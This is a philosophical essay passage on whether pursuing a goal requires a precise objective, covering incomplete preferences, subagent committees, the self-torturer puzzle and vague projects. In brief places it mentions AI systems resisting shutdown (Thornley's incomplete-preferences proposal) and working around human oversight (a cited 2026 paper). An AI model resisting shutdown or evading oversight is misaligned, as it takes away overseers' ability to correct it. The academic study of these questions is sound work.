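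Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. In reply, he describes a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. It arbitrarily picks the hay and starts walking. We can now predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along, since it could equally have set off for the water. What an agent does after adopting a plan isn't enough to show which other plans it would have found acceptable. Petersen also considers agents that haven't thought of all the options in advance. If no new options turn up, the gaps in their rankings don't close at all. If new options do turn up, the number of options the agent can't rank against each other permanently limits how much of the ranking gets filled in.

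This seems to be a good answer, though not to someone who thinks preferences are nothing more than patterns of actual choice. That person would have to say that the mule preferred hay, and also that someone who tosses a coin between two flights prefers the one she boards. Most people would regard the second claim as a reason to give up this view of preferences.

Thornley's title, which denies that coherence theorems exist, may still go too far. A commenter on his post offered a small one. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds and never pays a positive total to end up back where it started. If it would pay to move from world A to world B, and pay again to move from B to C, then it would demand payment to move from C back to A. The theorem does rule out a kind of exploitable preference. But an agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences,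 so the theorem assumes completeness. The commenter accepted this and agreed that no coherence theorem exists in Thornley's sense, but thought that sense was strange and that critics had already noticed the real issue.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but Thornley points out that the last three arguments assume the agent's preferences are complete. If the argument for completeness fails, the other three don't work against an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

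Exploitation also can't establish premise 1 for a simpler reason. The writer ends up with A-minus when she could have had A, and this is a loss only because she prefers A. Somebody who cared about nothing couldn't be exploited. So the argument works only if an agent with incomplete preferences already has aims that she can serve well or badly. At most, it shows that such an agent would do better with a more precise goal, not that she has no goal.

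A remaining argument is that agents come under some pressure to become more coherent. Grace (2021) defends a conclusion of this sort in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The pressure is plausible when preferences are circular, since the agent can pay repeatedly for trades that return it to where it started. It is weaker when preferences leave some options unranked, because an agent with a little foresight can keep such preferences without losing money.

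### Several utility functions at once

If an agent with incomplete preferences has no utility function, we need another way to describe its goal. Robert Aumann asked in 1962 what utility theory would look like without the completeness axiom. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave an influential answer for lotteries, replacing the single utility function with a set of them. The agent prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. When the functions rank two lotteries differently, the agent has no preference between them.

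Two functions are enough for the writer. Let u1 judge her options by how secure they are and u2 judge them by her literary ambitions:

| | A (contract, £10,000) | A-minus (contract, £9,900) | B (fellowship) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| u2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both functions put A above A-minus, so she prefers A to A-minus. But u1 puts A above B, while u2 puts B above A, so she ranks neither above the other. The same is true of A-minus and B. These are the preferences that the trap required.

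We can also mix the two functions. Give u1 a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and give u2 the remaining weight. Then A scores 2 + 8*w*, A-minus scores 1 + 8*w*, and B scores 5 − 5*w*. A always beats A-minus by exactly one point, but the position of B depends on the weight:

- If *w* is below 3/13, the order is B, A, A-minus.
- If *w* is between 3/13 and 4/13, the order is A, B, A-minus.
- If *w* is above 4/13, the order is A, A-minus, B.

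These are the only three strict orders that put A above A-minus. Adding all the mixtures to the set changes none of her preferences, since whenever u1 and u2 rank two options the same way, every mixture of them does too. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result of this type. Preferences that satisfy a standard set of axioms with completeness removed can be represented by a convex set of expected utilities, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members.

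The mixtures also explain what went wrong in the trap. Swapping A for B makes sense if *w* is 3/13 or less, and swapping B for A-minus makes sense if *w* is 4/13 or more. No weight meets both conditions, so if the writer makes both swaps, she has not acted well under any completion of her preferences. Keeping the fellowship, by contrast, is sensible at any low weight. Thornley's policy stops her from acting on one version of her goal at noon and an incompatible version at one o'clock, without requiring that either version be the true one.

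This is very close to Fine's account of vagueness, on which a claim is settled if it holds on every admissible way of making a word precise. Here the admissible precise goals are the mixtures, and it is settled that A is better than A-minus because A is better on every mixture.

The set containing u1 and u2 is an exact mathematical object, so a defender of premise 1 might say that it is the writer's determinate objective. But the set doesn't settle how well each outcome achieves her goal, and it leaves B neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good. If a set of disagreeing functions counts as a determinate objective, premise 1 becomes much easier to accept but no longer excludes much. And for a real person, it will usually be vague which functions belong in the set.

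Risky choices are harder. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two sealed envelopes contains the contract and which contains the fellowship, and somebody then adds a small bonus, worth half a point on both functions, to the left envelope. The left envelope has an expected utility of 5.5 on u1 and 4 on u2, compared with 5 and 3.5 for the right one, so the writer should prefer the left. But if she looked inside, she would have no preference, whether the bonus was with the contract or the fellowship. It is then unclear why she should prefer the left envelope before looking.

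Philosophers disagree about this case. On one principle, you must prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of better outcomes. On another, you may pick a gamble if it is guaranteed not to leave you with a less preferred outcome. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the first principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. That principle favours the left envelope, as does the rule that every utility function must agree. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* develops a new theory of choice to deal with another puzzle about incomplete preferences and uncertainty, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete.

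This may be the best remaining argument for completeness, since the two principles conflict only when preferences have gaps. But the envelope puzzle concerns what a person with an unsettled goal ought to do. Even if she ought to settle her goal, she would still be pursuing something until she did.

### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

The AI researcher John Wentworth has defended both sides of this question. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes an agent that prefers mushroom pizza when it has mushroom and pepperoni when it has pepperoni. It won't trade in either direction, so nobody can extract money from it through a circular series of trades. A single utility function could respect all the preferences it does have, but any such function would rank one topping above the other, as if the agent had a preference we hadn't discovered. Wentworth objects that there may be no such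 preference.

Wentworth suggests thinking of the agent as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member cares about pepperoni and the other about mushrooms, and each has an ordinary utility function. He argues that such a committee can represent any consistent preferences over a finite number of options. His main real example is a financial market, where each trader agrees only to trades that don't make him worse off, and the market as a whole has no preference between two ways of distributing wealth among its traders. The committee is again a set of utility functions, but Wentworth is willing to take its members more literally, and speculates that human behaviour may come from something like a negotiation between subagents.

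Four years later he changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a committee has an incentive to complete its preferences. John and David are sharing a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. Their utilities are as follows:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

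John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they have mushroom and can make only two trades, first mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade, so they are stuck with mushroom. Both would do better if John agreed in advance to accept the first trade in return for David agreeing to accept the second.

One of these offers could come up more often than the other, which would make the deal unfair. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. Suppose that in a hundred pizzas there will be 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 20 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees to allow every swap of the first kind, and David agrees to allow each swap of the second kind with a probability of one half. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, which leaves 10 fewer mushroom pizzas, 10 more pepperoni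 pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas. John and David each gain 10 points.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these has a reason to commit to more complete preferences, and that the only stable end point is a utility maximizer. The writer's preferences have the same structure as the pizza committee's, with A and A-minus in place of pepperoni and mushroom, and B in place of anchovy. So on Wentworth and Lorell's view, she too has a reason to make her goal more precise.

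How far this argument applies depends on whether the agent looks ahead. John and David need a contract because they are two people, and David could accept the anchovy and then veto the pepperoni. A single agent that plans in Petersen's way doesn't need one. If it knows that pepperoni is within reach, it won't stay with mushroom, because a better plan is available. It may stop at anchovy, but it doesn't consider anchovy worse than mushroom, so it hasn't lost anything. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their setup is odd, since the committee members think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. They reply that this can happen if somebody else, such as a designer, fixes a short-sighted agent's preferences beforehand. They also mention that John and David must have the same beliefs about which offers will come, because otherwise there may be no probabilities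 that both would accept.

So some agents probably have a reason to fill in the gaps in their preferences, mostly short-sighted ones whose commitments somebody can set in advance. This claim is much weaker than Omohundro's prediction about self-improving systems in general, although he might reasonably answer that the systems we build will often be short-sighted. Some people would also like to prevent the gaps from closing. Thornley has proposed deliberately giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they won't resist being shut down.

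Even where the incentive exists, it supports the looser view of goals. The committee signs the contract to get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and it already preferred pepperoni to mushroom when its preferences were incomplete. Because the contract is random, the complete ranking the committee will end up with is not determined in advance. If the committee had no goal until the draw, it is hard to see why it would hold the draw.

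### Success and error

Another argument for precise objectives is that aiming at something requires being able to miss it. If no fact settles whether an outcome hits the target, then missing is impossible, and so is aiming. A goal must therefore come with an exact standard of success.

The argument correctly assumes that a goal must be possible to fail at. But it then infers that no outcome is a hit or a miss because some outcomes are neither. Suppose rain has blurred the edge of the gold circle on an archer's target. For some arrows near the edge, there is no answer to whether they are in the gold. An arrow in the dead centre is still a hit, and an arrow in the next field is still a miss, so she can practise and tell that she is getting better. The writer's goal is similar, since a mediocre book in eight years fails on every version of it.

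Someone might argue that a vague boundary can be stretched without limit. If an arrow in the gold of a target is still in the gold when we move it a hair's breadth outwards, and the same is true of every further hair's breadth, then every arrow is in the gold, including one that missed the target. Reasoning like this does get people into trouble. The self-torturer in the title of Tenenbaum and Raffman's paper accepts one imperceptible harm after another and ends up in a clearly bad state. But the case is puzzling only because that end state is clearly a failure.

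An exact standard also doesn't guarantee the possibility of error. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system's behavioural objective as, roughly, the objective we would infer from watching what it does. They note that even a bottle cap arguably has one, which gives a score of 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. We can construct a similar objective for any deterministic behaviour. The bottle cap's objective is precise, since it settles every case, but the cap can't fail at it. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly find it neither interesting nor useful to know that the cap optimizes it.

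Exactness isn't what makes error possible, since the bottle cap has an exact standard but cannot be in error, and the writer can fail in many ways despite having an inexact standard.

The argument is still right that where a goal is unsettled, the agent can't be wrong by the standard of that goal. Somebody who applies Fine's invented number word to 14, the one case it leaves open, hasn't made a mistake. Similarly, if the writer takes the contract over the fellowship, her goal gives no grounds for saying she chose wrongly. This is harmless if such choices are rare. But if every choice she ever faced were like this, the goal would never guide her, and saying that she was pursuing it would add nothing to a description of what she did. How indeterminate a goal can be and still be pursued therefore depends partly on which choices the agent faces.

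### Definitions that build in an objective

Some AI researchers define their terms in ways that already imply that goals must be precise objectives, so they don't argue for the claim. The most influential definition is from Hubinger and colleagues, who describe an optimizer as a system whose search is guided by an explicitly represented objective. On their account, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behaviour alone can't show whether it is one. A plant that grows toward the light, for example, may be following a rule that natural selection favoured, without trying to achieve anything.

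There are good reasons to single out programs that contain an explicit objective and search for ways to score well on it. We can ask what the objective is, compare it with what the designers wanted, and worry about what the program would do in a new environment. These are reasons to study such programs, but they don't show that nothing else has goals. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives, but they write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

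It is also unclear whether people count as optimizers under this definition. Hubinger and colleagues mention an objective function stored in the human brain. If the writer has one, and it ranks every possible book against every other, then her goal is determinate even though she can't inspect it. But they mention it as part of an analogy with evolution that they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny, and nobody has found such a function in a writer's brain. If she has none, then by their definition she isn't an optimizer and so has no goal in their sense of the word. Most people would take this to show only that their sense of the word is a special one.

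One can instead define goal-directedness by behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper about why AI systems might work around human oversight, requires that a system's behaviour be well approximated by maximizing, or nearly maximizing, some objective function V. Nobody needs to have specified V, and the system doesn't need to represent it. This definition includes people more easily, since the writer's behaviour may be close enough to maximizing something.

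This definition alone doesn't imply a determinate objective. For the calculations in the rest of the paper, Clark adds further assumptions, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which require the agent's preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy independence. He says explicitly that his argument doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences of the kind Thornley proposes. So his paper derives consequences for goal-directed things that have complete preferences, but gives no reason to think that all goal-directed things must have them.

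Clark notes that measuring goal-directedness by his definition shows that some V approximates the system's behaviour well, not that any particular V is the system's own. If the writer keeps her £10,000 contract whenever somebody offers her the same contract for £9,900, then u1, u2 and every mixture of them account for her behaviour equally well. She counts as goal-directed on Clark's definition, though nothing in it picks out one of these functions as her goal. His definition therefore fits the weak reading of premise 1 but does not support the strong one.

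## How people pursue vague and changing goals

Anyone who thinks people can pursue vague goals has to explain how such a goal bears on what a person does at a particular time. The novelist wants very much to write a good book, but one more hour at her desk will hardly ever determine whether she writes one, and an hour in the garden would be more pleasant. If she reasons this way every afternoon, she will never write the book. Philosophers have mostly approached this problem through a thought experiment about a man who gets rich by hurting himself.

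### The self-torturer

The case comes from Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). In the 1994 text, in his collection *Morality and Action*, a man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each step raises the current by too little for him to feel. At the start of each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He must then either leave it there or advance it by one, and he can never turn it back. Each advance earns him $10,000.

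At any setting he seems to have a good reason to advance, since he would be $10,000 richer and feel no different. After 1,000 weeks, or a little over 19 years, he would have $10 million. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and eventually he would be in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) points out that the pain needn't be very intense at any one moment to ruin the man's life, because it never stops.

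The self-torturer prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences go in a circle, like those of the diner who kept paying to swap pizzas, so no utility function can represent them. But his preferences look ordinary, while the diner's look like a quirk. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore compares him to a smoker who would always rather quit after the next cigarette than before it, but would rather quit now than never. Portmore also describes an official who would always rather order one citizen fewer to cut carbon emissions, but would rather order everyone than no one.

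Portmore shows that the case leads to a contradiction if we make some natural assumptions. Suppose the self-torturer always does what he ought to do. At 0, he could advance to 1 and stop there, which he prefers to staying at 0, so he ought to advance. The same is true at every later setting, so he will go all the way to 1,000. But he prefers staying at 0 to ending up at 1,000, so he ought not to take the first step. The conclusion that he ought to advance relies on what he could do afterwards, while the conclusion that he ought not to relies on what he would do. Portmore thinks we should consider only what he could do while responding properly to his reasons. Advancing might then be the better option at some setting without being what he ought to do. This removes the contradiction, but we still need to know at which settings advancing is an improper response.

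Tenenbaum and Raffman consider what they call the obstinate solution, which is that the man's preferences are irrational and he should get new ones. They find it unsatisfying because it doesn't explain what is wrong with preferences that seem normal. They take a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy more seriously. Suppose the man tries the settings many times, in different orders, and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, which is evidence that the next setting hurts slightly more. He should therefore expect every step to add a little pain, and at some point the added pain will outweigh another $10,000.

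Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a similar puzzle arises even when there are no hidden differences. Suppose that each cigarette carries a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a fatal cancer, whatever the smoker has done before. Ten cigarettes carry a risk of about one in 10,000, while 200,000 cigarettes, or a pack a day for 27 years, carry a risk of about 86%. If every cigarette is equally pleasant, the smoker faces the same choice each time. So an expected utility maximizer with stable preferences should smoke every cigarette or none, unless she is exactly indifferent. But somebody who smokes a few and then quits to avoid endangering her life unduly seems quite sensible.

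### One requirement and many permissions

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that we go wrong by looking for a mistake in some particular turn of the dial. They begin with an ordinary vague project, writing a book, and claim that five things are true of it:

- Finishing the book takes many momentary actions.
- You could have skipped any one of them and still written the book.
- On many occasions there is something else you would rather do, given how unlikely it is that working now will make a difference.
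- If you had done the other thing on every such occasion, you would not have written the book.
- At every moment when you could work on the book, you would rather work on it than never write it at all.

They admit that the last claim is stronger than they need, since life might be very unpleasant for someone who wrote at every possible moment. The claim only needs to hold for many moments.

The vagueness of "a good book" is only part of the difficulty in pursuing it. Suppose you want to give hair-growth products to all and only the bald, and you can do it by pressing one button. It may be vague whether you succeeded, but there is no puzzle about when to act. Or suppose you want to buy milk on the way home and pass seven shops that sell it. You needn't stop at any particular shop, but if you have passed six without buying milk, you must stop at the seventh. Unlike the shopper, a writer never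 reaches a point where, given everything she has done so far, she must type now or the book will fail. Tenenbaum and Raffman call her spells of typing "general means" because she has to do enough of them, but no particular one is necessary or sufficient.

Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a vague project, such as writing a book, comes with one requirement and many permissions. The requirement is the familiar one that you take the means necessary to your end, and it applies to what you do over the whole period, which they call the extended perspective. The punctate perspective concerns a single moment, and covers which actions are open to you and what each would contribute to your ends. At a given moment you are often permitted to work on the book even though, considering that moment alone, you would prefer to do something else. Suppose you put down the newspaper at four o'clock on a Sunday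 and go back to your desk, and later realise that you would have finished the book even if you had read one more article. You probably won't regret your decision, and they see nothing irrational in that.

So a whole pattern of behaviour can be irrational even if no single act in it is. The decision theorist Paul Weirich disagrees. He holds that it is rational to swim the English Channel only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time. If he is right, someone who wastes ten years and never writes her book must have made a mistake at some particular moment, which is hard to believe.

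The self-torturer, on this account, has two vague projects: living a relatively pain-free life and making enough money. Because of the first project, he is permitted to refuse any offer in the series. But if he refused from the start, he wouldn't make enough money, so he has to refuse a later offer instead. He is rational if he ends up with an acceptable amount of both. The account doesn't favour stopping at setting 25 over stopping at 26.

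Tenenbaum and Raffman want their account to respect a principle they call Non-Segmentation. A rational person who faces the whole series must stop before the last setting, but if somebody offers him a single step on its own, he may take it, and perhaps he must. For example, Barry has chronic back pain, and researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It seems fine for him to accept, even if his back already hurts as much as the device would at a sensible stopping point. A variant of the original case, in which the self-torturer has amnesia, supports the same idea. He forgets his earlier choices, thinks his pain comes from an injury and doesn't expect any more offers. He takes the money each time and ends up in agony, but he doesn't seem irrational. So it matters that the ordinary self-torturer knows he is in a series.

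One might still wonder how Tenenbaum, who keeps leaving his cake for the radio, knows when to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that when people take such breaks, like browsing the web in the middle of writing an important memo, they usually stop in time without using any method for deciding when. They suppose that some brute psychological mechanism makes you stop when you do. It doesn't justify your stopping at that second rather than the next one, but rationality requires only that you stop at an acceptable point.

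This explains how a goal can guide someone without settling every choice. The goal rules out some ways of spending a year and leaves most afternoons open. The account relies, however, on a notion of acceptability, which Tenenbaum and Raffman say depends on the end itself. For example, if a friend who owns a vanity press published your collected Facebook posts, you would have a book, but you would not have completed your project.

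### Heaps and averages

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, thinks these cases give us no reason to abandon utility maximization. He sees them as versions of the sorites, the paradox of the heap. If removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, we can keep removing grains and conclude that five grains are a heap.

Elson borrows a case from Richard Tuck, in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills, by nightfall. One stone can't make the difference between a cairn and a few stones, so he might as well put off starting, and he can repeat this reasoning until it is too late. Elson first makes the case precise. A cairn is exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units of utility. Each stone takes half an hour to move and loses the shepherd 4 units, because he misses some television. He has ten hours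 until nightfall, so he should watch television for two and a half hours and then work for the rest, for a total of 200 − 60 = 140. At each half-hour before he should start, waiting maximizes his utility. Once the two and a half hours are up, it no longer does, because he would lose the cairn.

Suppose it is vague how many stones make a cairn. On most theories of vagueness, including Fine's, some stone still turns the pile into a cairn, but we can't say which. So waiting doesn't always maximize the shepherd's utility, and utility maximization doesn't require him to spend the day watching television.

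Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated something like this in a footnote. The self-torturer, they say, isn't just looking for the last bearable pain, because at each step he also has to judge whether the money makes up for the extra pain. Elson replies that this comparison can be vague too. He distinguishes binary desires, such as the desire to see a polar bear, which you either satisfy or don't, from essentially comparative desires, such as the desire for more money, which have no threshold. The self-torturer's desires for more money and less pain are both comparative. In Elson's model, each step adds 5 units of utility from money, while the disutility of the pain grows by about a third. His functions give these values:

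| Setting | Money | Pain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

He should stop at 10. At 15 the money still outweighs the pain overall, but each step after 10 adds pain that outweighs the extra money. A real person's preferences won't be this exact, so there will be a range of settings where it is unsettled whether stopping maximizes utility. Stopping anywhere outside that range definitely doesn't. Elson therefore thinks the man should simply pick a point within the range.

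This seems to be a good defence of utility maximization, but it isn't much help to the view that a goal must be a determinate objective. If it is unsettled which setting is best, the man has no such objective, yet Elson still tells him what to aim for. In practice, his advice is close to Tenenbaum and Raffman's. They disagree mainly about whether there is one particular step in the middle that the man shouldn't take.

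Elson's model still has two problems. First, he sets aside the assumption that the steps are imperceptible, which he concedes is a difficulty for every view. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so if a step feels no worse, it is hard to see how refusing $10,000 could be justified. Second, the cigarettes don't fit the model well. Each carries the same risk and gives the same pleasure, so there is no point, blurred or sharp, at which the risk of another cigarette starts to outweigh its pleasure.

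Chappell objects in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) that the steps don't all look worthwhile, even one at a time. Suppose a hundred equal increases in pain together outweigh a hundred payments. Then the average increase outweighs the average payment. If the early steps are worth taking, the later ones must be worse than average, so the hundredth is not worth taking even on its own. Chappell concludes that Non-Segmentation is false and that there is no real puzzle.

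The reasoning is valid if each setting *k* has a value *v*(*k*). Then *v*(100) − *v*(0) is the sum of the hundred step-by-step differences, and a sum can't be negative unless one of its terms is. But someone with circular preferences doesn't assign the settings such values, and the dispute is about whether he should. Chappell's assumption is very plausible if each step hurts a little more. If the man can't feel the difference, Chappell has to say that a step can make his pain worse without making it feel worse.

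Chappell also denies that anybody cares about a vague threshold such as a "relatively pain-free life". If the borderline cases lie between 20 and 25 points of pain, it would be absurd to mind going from 19 to 25 more than going from 0 to 19 just because of where an English phrase stops applying. In *Do we have Vague Projects?*, he says the same about restful sleep and about the shepherd, who cares only whether his pile guides him, not whether it counts as a cairn.

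Chappell seems to be right about pain. But even if we replace vague goals with graded ones, we still need to assess whole patterns of action. On his view, the novelist may still be unable to rank an ambitious book against a safe one. If she switches between them every month for ten years, she will finish neither. Yet her preferences permitted every switch, just as they permitted the two swaps that cost her £100.

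Tenenbaum's later book, *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), extends the main idea of the joint paper. He argues that whether someone is rational over a period doesn't depend only on whether she is rational at each moment in it. Elson could treat Tenenbaum's cake as another heap, where it is unsettled which moment is the last one for leaving the radio. But he and Tenenbaum would agree about which cakes had clearly failed, and neither would require the cook to know the exact minute.

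### Plans that nobody made

Another natural answer to the puzzle is that the self-torturer should make a plan and stick to it. Quinn thought a reasonable plan remains binding as long as it correctly anticipated the facts. Michael Bratman argued that someone who abandons his plan to stop at a certain setting should expect to slide all the way to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't see why he should expect this. Suppose he plans to stop at 25, goes on to 26 and stops there. He has more money than he would have had at 25 and can't feel the difference, so it is hard to see what he did wrong.

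White's simpler objection is that some people don't make plans. A man might just assume that he will stop before the pain gets too bad, but go all the way to 1,000. He hasn't broken any plan, but he has made a serious mistake. Failing to plan isn't the main error, because another man who also made no plan might stop at a reasonable point and avoid it.

White also finds permissions unsatisfactory. Suppose that a nuclear power plant near your office is leaking radiation, and you can either evacuate or stay and work on an article. The article is a vague project, and typing is a general means to it. But the deadline is far off, you could easily write at home, and staying would probably shorten your life. It would be absurd if you were permitted to stay, so we need to know when a vague project gives you a permission. The obvious rule is that you must take an option that substantially helps one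 of your projects if the alternative makes no real difference to any of them. That rule excludes staying in the office, but it also seems to require the self-torturer to take the money every time.

White's own solution is that the self-torturer should advance only if that step could have been part of a plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start. To determine which plans are reasonable, White tentatively adopts a proposal from Erik Carlson. If the man's preferences between any two settings are determinate, he should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one, which is setting 10 with Elson's numbers. If his preferences are unsettled, he should compare only settings far enough apart for his preferences to be clear, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he prefers 300 to every earlier setting on this list, but likes 350 less than one of them, he should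 plan to stop at 300.

This makes the man's earlier options relevant even though he can't go back to them, which looks like the mistake of worrying about sunk costs. White answers with an example. You have promised to bring home milk. If the shop on your way happens to close early, you have an excuse for not going to another one farther away. But if it closes while you are in the pub with friends, you have to make the longer trip, because you are responsible for the whole sequence of going to the pub and coming home without milk, not only for the last part. Similarly, someone who advances the dial from 399 to 400 is also advancing it from 0 to 400, and he has to be able to defend that.

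White's rule gives the self-torturer more guidance than a list of permissions does, and it relies only on comparisons that are clear to him. But it applies only if he could have known enough at the start to make a plan, and if nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly since. The self-torturer meets those conditions because Quinn stipulated his circumstances in detail, whereas a novelist with ten years of work ahead of her rarely does. White notes that any plan he could have made last week for today's email would be too vague to help him now.

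Reasoning about means also has a more basic limit. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a man named Harry who wants to make as much money as possible and to live completely free of pain. Once he learns about the dial, he should realise that he can't do both and revise at least one of his goals. But reasoning about means may not be enough for him to work out which one to revise, or how.

### Goals that take shape along the way

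Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view in his 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*. In the 1970s, David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that Aristotle's remark is compatible with a good deal of thinking about ends. Someone who wants a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday usually has only a very vague description of what she wants. She has to work out what would count as satisfying or interesting, and Wiggins thinks she can't look for means until she has.

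That last claim seems too strong. The novelist can turn down invitations before she knows what kind of good book she wants to write, since she will need the time for nearly any kind. She has to settle the question only when different answers would call for different actions. But Wiggins is right that much practical thinking involves settling such questions rather than finding causes.

Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) gives a detailed account of this process. Roughly, one end specifies another if anything that achieves the more definite end also achieves the original one, and if the added details are relevant to it. For example, "write a good novel about my grandmother's village" specifies "write a good book". Specifying an end can also resolve conflicts. If the self-torturer wants a life relatively free of pain, he can decide that this means being able to sleep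 through the night, and then take some of the money. Harry wants a life completely free of pain, which leaves him nothing to specify, so he has to give up part of what he wanted.

Bratman's theory of plans, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explains how a partly specified goal can be useful before its details are settled. Our plans are typically partial because we can't foresee everything and don't have time to think it all through in advance. Suppose the novelist decides to write her book this year, but doesn't decide how. She now has to work out how to free up the time, and she has a reason not to consider a job that would leave her none. She has to fill in the details only when she needs them. Her plan is also fairly stable, so she doesn't reconsider it every morning. She can do all this without being able to rank every possible book.

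Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. A student might take a class in classical music because she wants to learn to appreciate it. She can't fully see what is good about the music, since that is what she hopes to learn. A good grade gives her one reason to listen to a symphony, but she would think something had gone wrong if it were her only reason. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate reasons she will grasp properly only if she succeeds. The student knows her present understanding of her goal is inadequate and expects to correct it.

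Someone who wants to appreciate classical music may still have a determinate goal. Perhaps she wants what people who already appreciate it have, whatever that is, just as someone can want the same make of car as her neighbour without knowing which make it is. Someone trying to find a style of her own is a harder case, because nobody else already has that style and there may be no fact yet about which style would satisfy her.

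When a person's goal changes in these ways, she may still be pursuing the same thing. She clearly is if she has only specified her goal, because whatever achieves the new goal also achieves the old one. But people often change their goals more than this. Suppose the novelist was writing a biography of her grandmother, found that most of the letters were missing and decided to write a novel instead. No novel is a biography, so she hasn't specified her original goal, but it would be odd to say that she had abandoned the project. Her research and her first chapter still count as progress, and she is still trying to do justice to her grandmother's life. If she had given up on the biography and opened a restaurant, almost none of her work would count toward the new goal.

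So a changed goal seems to belong to the same pursuit if enough of the earlier work and enough of the reasons for doing it carry over. "Enough" is vague, and small changes can add up. The novel might become a play, and the play might lead her into designing stage lighting, until nothing of the biography is left. There may be no single change at which one pursuit ended and another began. But the looser view of goals requires only that she was pursuing something at each stage, and she was.

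### What keeps a pursuit on course

None of these accounts relies on a precise end, so something else must keep people on course. Four things do most of the work, and we can see how much each one matters by asking what happens without it:

- Recognizing clear failure. If the self-torturer didn't mind ending up at 1,000, he would have no reason to stop anywhere. Tenenbaum and Raffman, Elson and White all assume that he does mind, whatever they think about the settings in the middle.
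- Correcting oneself. The amnesiac also dislikes severe pain, but he can't adjust in time, because he doesn't know what he has already done or what is coming. Someone with a vague goal needs some sense of how far along she is.
- Planning. A person can do without a plan in simple cases, as when the man stops at 26 without having decided to. It is harder to do without one when a project takes years or when other people have to rely on her.
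- Understanding what one is doing. This lets the novelist reject the vanity-press book and count the change from biography to novel as part of the same project.

The first two seem to be necessary for pursuing a vague goal, and planning doesn't. It is less clear how much a person has to understand. The music student understands her goal poorly, and White thinks the self-torturer is responsible for going from 0 to 400 even if he never thought of it that way. In the memo example, a brute mechanism may get you back to work. In that case your understanding doesn't stop the browsing, though it may still make the memo your project and the browsing a break from it.

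## Goals as sets of acceptable outcomes

A target-seeking torpedo doesn't understand what it is doing, but it corrects its course when the ship turns, and it can clearly miss. Correcting course and being able to fail seemed to be the two things a person needs to pursue a vague goal, so perhaps a thing can have a goal without having projects or plans. On one view, a system has a goal if it tends to reach one of a certain set of outcomes, called the target set, from many different starting points and despite interference. Any outcome in the set satisfies the goal. A passenger walking through a train looking for a free seat has a goal of this kind, since she doesn't mind which seat she gets.

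Treating a goal as a set of acceptable outcomes seems to suit inexact goals well, because it doesn't require a full ranking of outcomes. Whether it allows for unsettled goals depends on how sharp the set's boundary is.

### Feedback, persistence and "good enough"

The torpedo example comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper calls active behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with some other object or event. For the torpedo, the final condition is hitting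 the ship. A clock was made for a purpose, but its movement has no such final condition.

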